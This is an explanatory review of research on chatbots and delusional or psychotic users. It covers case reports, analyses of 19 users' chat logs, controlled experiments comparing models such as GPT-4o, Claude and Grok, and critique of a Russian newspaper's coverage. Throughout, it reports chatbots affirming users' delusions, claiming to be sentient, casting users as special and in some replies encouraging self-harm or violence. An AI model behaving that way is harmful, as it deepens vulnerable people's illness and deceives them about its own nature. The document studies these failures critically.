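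Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated, spoke rapidly and jumped from one idea to the next. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotic drugs in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. Her doctors diagnosed unspecified psychosis and had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

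Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the two earlier drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and had long conversations with it about their relationship. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept little because of air travel and again came to believe she was in touch with her brother. She also thought that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, responded to cariprazine and left after three days. She planned to use ChatGPT only for work from then on.

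### Which role fits the case

Each of the four Vanderbilt roles fits some part of Ms. A's story. The chatbot looks like a catalyst because she had no earlier psychosis. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Pierre says that the idea of talking to her brother arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use and that "there was no precursor". But the Vanderbilt definition of a catalyst requires a previously healthy person, and a rater might not count someone in treatment for depression, anxiety and ADHD as healthy.

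Ms. A was also the one who raised the possibility that her brother had left an AI version of himself. The log can show when she first typed the idea, but not when she first had it or how firmly she believed it at the time. She told her doctors that she had long been prone to "magical thinking". A rater who gave weight to this and to her lack of sleep could call ChatGPT an amplifier.

There is also a good case for calling ChatGPT a co-author, since it came up with the resurrection tools. "Magical realism" is a kind of fiction, so ChatGPT may have been writing something like a story while Ms. A read it as fact. She also believed that ChatGPT was testing her, which makes it an object of her delusions.

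ChatGPT's role may also have changed between the two episodes. Pierre and colleagues write that the delusions in the second episode arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, so "object" fits that episode best. The Vanderbilt raters seem to have given each patient a single role, so they would have had to choose one to cover both episodes.

Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped form the patient's delusions in her first episode, and the messages they quote support this. It is harder to know whether she would have become psychotic without the chatbot. Her rapid speech and racing ideas are typical of mania, and a chatbot's agreement about her brother doesn't obviously explain them. Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis, made worse by lack of sleep. The conversations may have harmed her partly by keeping her awake.

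She fell ill while using ChatGPT, recovered in hospital and fell ill again after going back to it. This is a little like an experiment, but other factors could have contributed. She was short of sleep and taking a stimulant and an antidepressant both times, and she had stopped her antipsychotic before the relapse. The second episode suggests that she could become delusional without much flattery from a chatbot. GPT-4o could still have contributed to the first, because a delusion that has formed once may return more easily.

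Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause but seemed to have reinforced her emerging delusions. Paul Appelbaum, a Columbia psychiatrist, said that it may be hard to tell in a single case whether a chatbot triggered delusions or amplified them.

The case also raises doubts about education as a safeguard, because Ms. A had worked with language models and understood well how they function. Pierre and colleagues suggest studying whether teaching people more about AI would prevent such episodes. In a published reply, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla argues that the problem lies less in individual products than in presenting them as "AI" at all.

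### Cases with drugs, illness or stress

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who came to the emergency department at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire. He did freelance work with AI and had been working longer and longer hours on what he called "quantum research", asking chatbots questions and generating symbols. He believed one symbol referred to his childhood. After an argument with his parents, he went to a hotel, where he began to feel that unseen forces were targeting him because of his work, and he called the police.

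The man had already had psychosis brought on by cannabis and anabolic steroids. His father said the man was using cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone, and laboratory tests supported this. He refused admission, and the doctors had no legal grounds to keep him, so he left the next day.

Caldwell and Ho think AI probably made the man's symptoms worse, mainly because he gave up sleep to work with it. This would make AI an amplifier in Torous's sense, but perhaps not in the Vanderbilt study's, because Caldwell and Ho quote no chat log showing whether it reinforced distorted ideas. The drugs alone could have caused the psychosis, and AI could have become its subject because the man spent his days working with it.

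Even a log doesn't remove this difficulty. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. These symptoms closely match the content of the messages, but she also had cold symptoms, a mild fever, a week of total insomnia and confusion that came and went. Those can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, which her doctors investigated extensively.

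Shah and Morrin describe another London case in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. In the chat log, the chatbot supported the delusions of a man in his thirties and contradicted medical advice.

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has reported the largest group of patients from one clinician. In August 2025 he wrote on social media that he had seen a dozen people enter hospital after "losing touch with reality because of AI" (Harrison Dupré, *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*). He was more cautious in interviews. According to TBPN Digest's *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025), he said that AI does not create psychosis but can speed up and intensify it in people already vulnerable through lack of sleep, drug use or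 acute stress. He also stressed that the 12 were only his own patients.

AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary* describes Sakata's 12 patients as isolated young and middle-aged adults. *San Francisco psychiatrist warns of rise in AI psychosis cases*, a summary of a Business Insider interview, says most were men aged 18 to 45, often in fields such as engineering. San Francisco has many engineers, and they probably took up chatbots early, so this doesn't show that engineers are at higher risk. Psychosis also often begins in young adulthood, with or without a chatbot. Without a count of Sakata's other patients, we can't tell whether isolation, drug use or engineering jobs were more common among the 12 than among the rest.

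### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They recruited people through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred others whose stories they had investigated. Some logs came from family members.

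The final sample had 19 users. The team left out logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to process and logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study's best-known figure is that users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages. This describes how much of these users' conversations was delusional. It can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users have delusions, because every log in the sample had to contain them. The researchers also had no diagnoses, so it is unclear how many of the 19 had psychosis.

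One user wrote 31% of all the messages, and three wrote more than half. The researchers calculated each percentage separately for each user and then averaged the results, so that the heaviest users would not dominate. Of the messages for which the model was known, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o.

Nine of the 19 users had pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. Beliefs about conscious AI were a main theme for nine, and three felt that somebody was watching them. One user discussed physics with a chatbot, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another showed a chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something secret.

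Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about similar experiences for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Their conversations with chatbots often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or work on a grand theory. This agrees with the logs but doesn't independently confirm them, because many of the interviewees had also given their logs to Moore's team.

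### How often the chatbots agreed or claimed to be sentient

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each for one kind of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. There were almost 400,000 messages, too many to read closely, so they used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes. For each code, Gemini scored a message from 0 to 10, using the three messages before it as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those about self-harm, violence and a few other subjects.

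To check the coding, three members of the team judged 20 messages for each code. The table compares some of the main results with that check.

| Code | Average share of messages | Messages Gemini flagged in the check | Flagged messages the human majority accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 18 | 15 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 13 | 4 |
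| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 12 | 9 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 14 | 13 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 12 | 8 |

The chatbots encouraged or affirmed the user in about 65% of messages. Singh reports in *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study* that they agreed with more than half of users' delusional messages. Moore and colleagues also measure sycophancy more broadly, and put it at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. This broader measure includes messages that only summarise what the user has said, which a good therapist also does, so the 65% figure better reflects agreement.

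The results for sentience are among the most reliable in the study. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings in about a fifth of their messages, and in 18 of the 19 logs they did so at least five times. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient. The chatbots were telling them the same thing, so a user who believes it isn't simply misunderstanding the technology.

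The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. News reports repeated that chatbots described the user as special in nearly 38% of replies, but a majority of the human raters agreed with Gemini on only four of the 13 messages it flagged. If that rate held for the whole set, the true share would be about 12%. The 15.5% figure for delusional user messages could be too high or too low. Four of the 12 messages Gemini flagged were false alarms, but two of the eight it did not flag were delusional.

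One of the 19 users in the study died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The team found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of them, and encouraged or assisted it after about 10%. The paper gives two different figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence in response to the 82 messages about it, a third in one place and 17% in another. Neither is reliable as a general rate, because only two users sent five or more violent messages, and a majority of the human reviewers agreed with Gemini on just three of the ten chatbot messages it flagged as assisting violence.

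Singh reports that OpenAI, which helped fund the research, replied that the users were a small group selected because they had reported harm, and that the results do not reflect typical use or its newest models. The first point is correct, and Moore and colleagues make it themselves, but it does not change what the chatbots wrote to these 19 people.

### What predicted longer conversations

Romantic messages, whether from the user or the chatbot, went with conversations more than twice as long. Chatbot claims of sentience went with conversations more than 50% longer. To obtain these figures, Moore and colleagues fitted the following equation for each code:

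log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (position in the conversation) + error

The position is the fraction of the conversation already over, and *e* to the power of β₁ is the ratio of remaining lengths. If β₁ is 0.7, messages with the code have about twice as many messages after them as other messages at the same position.

The result means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, not that conversations last longer once romance begins. For messages at the same relative position in their conversations, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. For example, at the halfway point, 500 messages remain in a conversation of 1,000 and 50 in a conversation of 100.

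The equation also doesn't account for differences between users. Someone who treats a chatbot as a partner may write to it all evening, much longer than someone who asks it a question for work. According to the abstract, these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. The paper's conclusion that such themes "promoted" very long conversations is therefore too strong.

The finding that chatbots returned users' affection has a similar problem. Moore and colleagues write that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages. The number must be a ratio of odds, because multiplying the usual probability by 7.4 would give more than 100%. If the usual probability were 30%, odds 7.4 times as high would raise it to about 76%. This is still a large increase, but part of it comes from mixing users who flirted constantly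 with users who hardly ever did.

### Whether the user or the chatbot led

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to study who influenced whom. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. These percentages alone don't show who led, because chatbot replies are usually longer and so have more room for a delusional statement.

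The researchers built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with each turn. They estimated four kinds of influence. The table gives strength in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for the influence to fall by half.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average strength across the logs |
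|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from a user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect almost vanished within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but stronger after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was the strongest on average. A delusional message from it roughly tripled the odds of another. This is expected because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues. Starting a new conversation should weaken the effect, but one of the 19 users pasted a ritual message into conversation after conversation to bring back the same personality.

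Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users, and it matched the logs much less well. Knowing what the chatbot had written helped to predict the user's next message, even when the model already accounted for the user's earlier messages. This counts against the idea that chatbots only echo their users.

The link between delusional messages from the chatbot and from the user doesn't prove that the chatbot changed what the user believed, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. If the two spend an hour discussing a secret theory, both will produce delusional messages throughout because they are on the same topic. The coding could also exaggerate the link. Gemini labeled each message with the three previous messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could lead it to label an ambiguous answer from the user as delusional too. The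 labels also measure what people typed, which may differ from what they believed.

The logs cast doubt on one Vanderbilt result. The Vanderbilt raters classed the chatbot as a co-author in one case at most, yet several of the 19 logs contain ideas that the user and chatbot developed together. In one, the chatbot created a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then helped develop. The two studies covered different users, and those with elaborate theories may be more likely to join a support group than to enter a psychiatric clinic. But Kahlon and colleagues note that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it, so co-authorship may be more common among patients than the Vanderbilt count suggests.

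### Linking logs to medical records

Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, López González reports. Karthik Sarma, who leads the study, hopes to find markers in the logs that reveal or predict a mental health crisis. Companies could then use these markers to restrict a user's access or, for children, to alert parents.

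In the fall of 2026, according to UCSF Magazine, the team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their chat logs. Sarma had not announced any results. The study covers depression, mania and other illnesses as well as psychosis. The team wants to know, among other things, whether people use different words, or talk more or less, when they are depressed.

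This design could fix two weaknesses of the earlier work. The medical records would provide the diagnoses that Moore's team lacked, and the sample should include patients whose chatbot use did no harm. The researchers could check, for example, whether long conversations at night are more common before a psychotic episode than at other times, or whether patients with depression have just as many.

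Dated messages would also help researchers check for reverse causation. Suppose a patient's messages become confused in March, the chatbot starts to endorse strange ideas in April and the patient enters hospital in May. The log would suggest that the illness began before the chatbot's encouragement, which a note written in May might not reveal. But the log could not show whether the patient would have stayed out of hospital if the chatbot had disagreed in April. To test that, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's replies, which they can do safely only with simulated users. The sample will also depend on who agrees to take part, and patients who believe that ChatGPT is conscious and in danger may be among the least willing to share their conversations.

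## Experiments that send chatbots delusional messages

Researchers can safely vary the messages a chatbot receives by writing the user's side of the conversation. They can then send the same delusional message to several chatbots, and any difference in the replies must come from the chatbots or from chance. Researchers have run a number of these experiments since 2025. Most compare chatbots, and some include GPT-4o, the model that the Vanderbilt team suspected.

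### Psychotic and ordinary messages

Elaine Shen, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues tested ChatGPT with single messages in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025), which *JAMA Psychiatry* published in March 2026. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type, covering the five kinds of symptom in a standard interview for psychosis risk: unusual beliefs, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each statement with an ordinary one of similar length and structure. In an illustrative pair that is not from the study, one user writes that a neighbour's porch light is flashing a coded message, and the other writes that the light is flashing and needs a new bulb.

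On 28 and 29 August 2025 the team sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying customers; GPT-4o, the previous default; and the free version, which anyone could use without an account. Two clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2). When they disagreed, the team took the midpoint and rounded it down, which favoured ChatGPT because a 1 and a 2, for example, became a 1.

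Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* that the clinicians did not know which version had written a reply. But they could almost certainly tell which messages were psychotic. The comparison between versions is therefore less open to bias than the comparison between psychotic and ordinary messages.

All three versions received worse ratings for their replies to psychotic messages. The preprint of *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* gives the difference as odds ratios. For the free product, Dolan reports a ratio of 26, while Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports 43. Both figures are correct, because the team analysed the data in two ways.

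| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio, each version analysed separately (95% interval) | Odds ratio, versions analysed together (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 43 (18 to 113) | 26 (12 to 54) |
| GPT-4o | 14 (6 to 37) | not in the abstract |
| GPT-5 Auto | 9 (4 to 21) | 9 (3 to 24) |

An odds ratio of 26 means that the odds of a bad reply were 26 times as high, which is a smaller increase than 26 times as many bad replies. For example, if 10% of the free version's replies to ordinary messages were less than completely appropriate, the ratio would imply about 74% for psychotic messages, or roughly seven times as many. For GPT-5, the same starting point would give about 49%. These percentages are illustrations, since the abstract and the news reports give no raw rates.

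The free version did significantly worse than GPT-5. Jutla told Dolan that OpenAI had reported 900 million users and 50 million subscribers, so about 94% of users were not paying. People at risk of psychosis may also be poorer than average, and so less likely to pay.

The team found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4o's and GPT-5's replies, but the confidence intervals are so wide that GPT-5 could have been much better than GPT-4o or somewhat worse. Jutla also said that the two models produced inappropriate replies "at the same greatly elevated rate", which is too strong given that uncertainty.

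It is also unclear how many of the bad replies reinforced a delusion. According to Psychiatric News Alert, the researchers consider it important that a reply recognises the psychosis, avoids reinforcing it, acknowledges the urgency and offers resources. They plan to assess these separately in future. A reply that changed the subject could have been rated poorly without reinforcing a delusion. Messages expressing grandiosity or disorganised speech received worse replies than those expressing delusions, though this was an exploratory finding.

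Each message went to each version only once, in a new session. Jutla thinks the results may therefore underestimate the problem, because many of the reported cases involved very long conversations.

### What changed as the conversation grew longer

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how a long conversation affected five chatbots. In September 2025, a researcher at the City University of New York played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Lee talked to GPT-5 Instant for 116 turns. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

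The team held Lee's long conversation with a chatbot once, then gave the transcript to each of the five models as if that model had written the chatbot's side. The models received either no transcript, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a new message from Lee. In one message he proposed to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he said that his reflection was a malevolent being. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* gives the mistaken impression that Lee had long conversations with all five chatbots.

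Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour. The risk score is the average rating for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score covers challenging the delusion, showing concern, calming the conversation and directing Lee to outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the transcript |
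|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | High risk even without it; no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50, then levelled off |

Without the transcript, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness, but with all 116 turns it described itself as "an emergent mind". It still advised him to consult the prescriber about the medication, but it agreed that the drugs were dulling his view of the simulation and suggested that he record what he perceived without them.

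Gemini often discouraged a dangerous action while treating the belief behind it as true. For example, it urged Lee to stay on his medication so that he could keep cataloguing glitches in the simulation. When Lee hinted at suicide, Gemini argued against it only on the basis of the simulation's rules. Nicholls and colleagues consider this approach fragile, because the argument for staying alive would fail if Lee decided that Gemini was wrong about the rules.

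Claude typically stopped taking part in the shared story, admitted that "its" earlier replies had been wrong and urged Lee to contact someone he trusted. When Lee asked for help with a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 refused and instead drafted one in which he told them he was not coping. The safer models also made mistakes. In one reply after the full transcript, Claude assured Lee that it was not denying his "awakening".

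Two of the risk scores correspond closely to roles in the Vanderbilt study. The score for accepting a delusion matches the amplifier role, and the score for adding new material matches the co-author role. GPT-4o scored 2.13 for accepting Lee's delusions and 1.44 for adding to them, so it behaved more like an amplifier. Grok scored high on both (2.49 and 2.08). The Vanderbilt raters found many amplifiers and at most one co-author. This is roughly the expected result if many of the patients used a model like GPT-4o, but the records do not show which models they used.

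The raters scored praise separately, and it did not correlate with the other risks. Some of the most harmful replies contained no flattery but took the simulation for granted. In this experiment, agreement was the more dangerous part of sycophancy, so making a chatbot less flattering might not make it much safer for someone with delusions.

Nicholls and colleagues used the original version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The Vanderbilt team counted its later cases from that release. The model would already go along with a delusion then, a year before the update that users criticised as too flattering.

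The experiment cannot separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content. Lee's beliefs were far more extreme after 116 turns than after 50, so Claude and GPT-5.2 may have become more cautious because his illness was easier to recognise. The experiment also used only one story, and the team collected only one reply to most messages. One of Grok's worst replies was to a message in which Lee hinted at suicide. When the team sent that message five more times, four of the new replies also encouraged him.

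In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, researchers sent the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, to 15 models in November and December 2025. Each model continued its own conversation rather than a borrowed transcript. The simulated user began with stress, poor sleep and mildly strange experiences and gradually became psychotic. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem.

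GPT-4o recognised the problem on day 22. The three Claude 4.5 models did so between days 3 and 6, and the two versions of GPT-5.1 on days 7 and 14. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never did. The Claude 4.5 models repeatedly told the user to take a break from the chatbot, but GPT-5.1 never did, even after recognising the problem.

A chatbot can respond too early. The researchers describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response on day 3 as premature, and a person who is only tired and worried may not welcome a referral to a psychiatrist. The experiment included no ordinary user for comparison, so the researchers could not measure how often the quickest models would raise a false alarm.

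### The MIT simulation

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to map how a breakdown might unfold across many kinds of user. They started from 18 reported cases of harm, three each for psychosis, suicide, depression, anorexia, addiction and homicide. One case involved a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change.

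GPT-5 turned the cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, then wrote the users' messages. In the psychosis scenarios, symptoms progressed through four stages that clinicians use to describe rising risk. The team sent the messages to GPT-5 and three models with openly available weights: Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale, which is popular for role-play. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then labelled each reply as improving the user's situation, worsening it or making no difference.

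Of the replies that were not neutral, 49.6% in the psychosis scenarios counted as worsening the situation, compared with 23.3% in the depression scenarios. The models differed greatly. Euryale's replies worsened the situation in 61.4% of psychosis exchanges, whereas GPT-5's improved it in more than 70% of exchanges for every condition.

GPT-5 did worst in the first stage, where 20.8% of its replies across all six conditions worsened the situation, compared with 6.9% in the fourth. In an earlier simulation, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that users hinted at than ones they stated openly, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Both results are relevant to Vanderbilt's first-episode patients, since someone in the early stages may ask an odd question about a neighbour long before claiming there is a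 conspiracy.

But the MIT simulation could not show a chatbot making anyone worse. GPT-5 had written all the user's messages in advance, so the user became sicker however good the replies were. "Worsening" was GPT-5-mini's prediction of how a reply would affect a real person.

That prediction is open to doubt. GPT-5-mini received a description of each scenario, including the harm to expect, but not the earlier conversation. GPT-5 had written the messages it was answering, which may have made them easier to handle. Its good results contrast with the poor ratings from Shen and Jutla's clinicians, although the messages and standards were different. Nicholls and colleagues cite research in which AI judges overrated replies and missed failures that human experts noticed.

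Constanze Albrecht, who has a background in psychology, checked a random sample of the conversations for plausibility. Wong reports in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* that Albrecht's co-author Pat Pataranutaporn presented the work as a first step in the absence of better data. The work is most useful as a list of situations to test with people's real messages. The team did not test GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about ChatGPT in the period when most of the Vanderbilt cases occurred.

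### Newer models compared with GPT-4o

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tested models with real messages. The researchers took 589 extracts of up to 20 messages each from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm, most of them from the team's earlier study of logs. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, collected its reply and then moved on to the next message in the original log. GPT-5.1 judged the replies.

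| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm when the user raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
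| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

GPT-4o's new replies are a fairer baseline than the original replies in the top row. The researchers chose extracts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new replies would look better, including those from the same model. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions far less often when the team ran it again. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test left out.

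By that measure, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions about a thirtieth as often as GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.7 about a third as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better than GPT-4o, and Grok 4.20 was much worse. In an earlier check, GPT-5.1's judgements matched those of human raters roughly four times in five, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 1% and 62% is far too large to be explained by errors in its judgements.

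In *DelusionEval*, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the April 2024 version of its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. This result gives the Vanderbilt team's suspicion some support that the dates of its cases could not provide. The support is limited because the free version of ChatGPT, which many people used, ran on GPT-3.5 before May 2024, and *DelusionEval* did not include that older model.

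A model that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, endorsed delusions in 9.0% of replies, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the replies where that was called for. Even GPT-5.4 became less reliable in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies, up from 30.0%. It also endorsed or encouraged more delusional ideas as the history grew.

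By contrast, Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became safer with a longer history. The models and the conversations were both different. Lee's transcript was written to show a man plainly losing touch with reality, whereas hundreds of messages from a real log may include a lot of ordinary talk that makes the danger harder to spot. Real users also write far more than 116 turns, so the result from the real logs is more worrying.

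OpenAI's models seem to have improved only after the first version of GPT-5. In August 2025, Shen and Jutla could not distinguish GPT-5 from GPT-4o, and in September GPT-5 Instant helped build Lee's delusion. GPT-5.2 resisted the same delusion in December, and GPT-5.4 did well on the real logs. Recent models can still do badly, however. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, nearly twice the rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

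Companies can also change a model without changing its name, and most researchers test models through a programming interface instead of the app the public uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the interface with the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns. One of its raters wrote that GPT-5 in the chat app "redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". Nicholls and colleagues report that the same researchers retested one model after two months and found that its safety behaviour had reversed.

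The companies have since released further models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on its standard safety tests. Those tests cover user wellbeing among many other subjects, so the overall result does not show how the model answers a person with delusions.

### From a chatbot's reply to a patient's illness

The experiments make it much more plausible that chatbots amplify delusions. The Vanderbilt raters had no chat logs, so they could not check whether patients had misread harmless replies. In the experiments, GPT-4o and several other models confirmed delusions often enough that many patients who confided in them would probably have received such replies.

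Mehta and colleagues point out that an encouraging reply does not by itself show that delusional thinking increased more than it would have after a different reply. Contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative, often fails. If Lee were a real patient, he might have ignored Claude's advice, concluded that it was part of the simulation or moved to a chatbot that agreed with him. Nicholls and colleagues could not test any of this, and they do not know whether Claude's warmth would have made him more willing to seek help or more attached to Claude.

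Researchers cannot ethically assign patients with psychosis to a chatbot that is likely to confirm their delusions. Nicholls and colleagues suggest studying milder changes in belief in healthy volunteers. This would be safer, but a volunteer who becomes slightly more confident in an odd theory is very different from a patient hospitalized with psychosis.

Researchers could also use the differences between models to test whether replies that confirm delusions do harm. If they do, patients who use a chatbot that often endorses delusions should fare worse than similar patients who use one that rarely does. Comparing patients treated in the same months, when clinicians were equally alert to the problem, would avoid the main weakness of comparing cases before and after May 2024. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that people with stronger delusions seek out more agreeable chatbots.

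## How Kommersant reported the study and what Alisa AI said

On 12 October 2026, five days after the study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry*, the Moscow business daily Kommersant published three items about it within 15 minutes. The explanatory note, *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику*, gives the study's figures and is mostly accurate. The feature is headlined *Бот простит* ("The bot will forgive"), a pun on the Russian for "God will forgive". A short news summary, *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза*, repeats much of the feature word for word. Both the feature and the summary make chatbots look more dangerous than the study found them to be.

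| | Explanatory note (16:46) | Feature (16:58) | News summary (17:00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 73 patients | Three groups, described correctly | People "who ended up in hospital" after talking to AI | No mention |
| Patients with AI psychosis | 28 | 28 in the article, 73 in the page description | 28 |
| First episodes | 60.7% of the AI psychosis group, with percentages for the other two groups | 17 of the 28, but "more than half" of the whole sample in the opening | Same as the feature |
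| Alisa AI | No mention | A statement about itself | The same statement |

### Who the 73 patients were

According to the feature, the Vanderbilt team found 73 people "who ended up in hospital after a conversation with artificial intelligence". This is wrong about at least 45 of them. Of those, 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes. It may also be wrong about some of the remaining 28, who had AI psychosis, because the records presumably include outpatient visits.

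The hospital stays in Kommersant's feature may come from Лищук, whose report for N + 1 appeared on the day the study was published. His word for the care episodes usually means hospital admissions. Kommersant seems to have used his report, since both list the same two alternative names for AI psychosis in the same order. But Лищук explains that AI psychosis is not an officially recognised diagnosis. In the corresponding passage, Kommersant writes only that the term is already in use in the scientific literature, which makes it sound better established.

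The feature's web page also has a short description that search engines can show under the link. It contains the claim that the study "identified 73 patients with AI psychosis", although the article itself gives the correct number, 28.

The explanatory note has only small mistakes. Kommersant gives 32 as the patients' average age, but it is the median. It also writes that all 187 care episodes mentioned the "use" of AI, then correctly explains that one group had no confirmed use. The note is better than Lishchuk's report in one respect, because it says only that ChatGPT "was mentioned" in 53.6% of cases, not that patients used it.

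### What came first

The feature and the summary both open with the claim that more than half of the patients in the sample had delusions or hallucinations for the first time in their lives "after communicating with a neural network". That proportion is correct for the AI psychosis group, where 17 of 28 patients were in a first episode, but in the whole sample 28 of 73 patients (38%) were.

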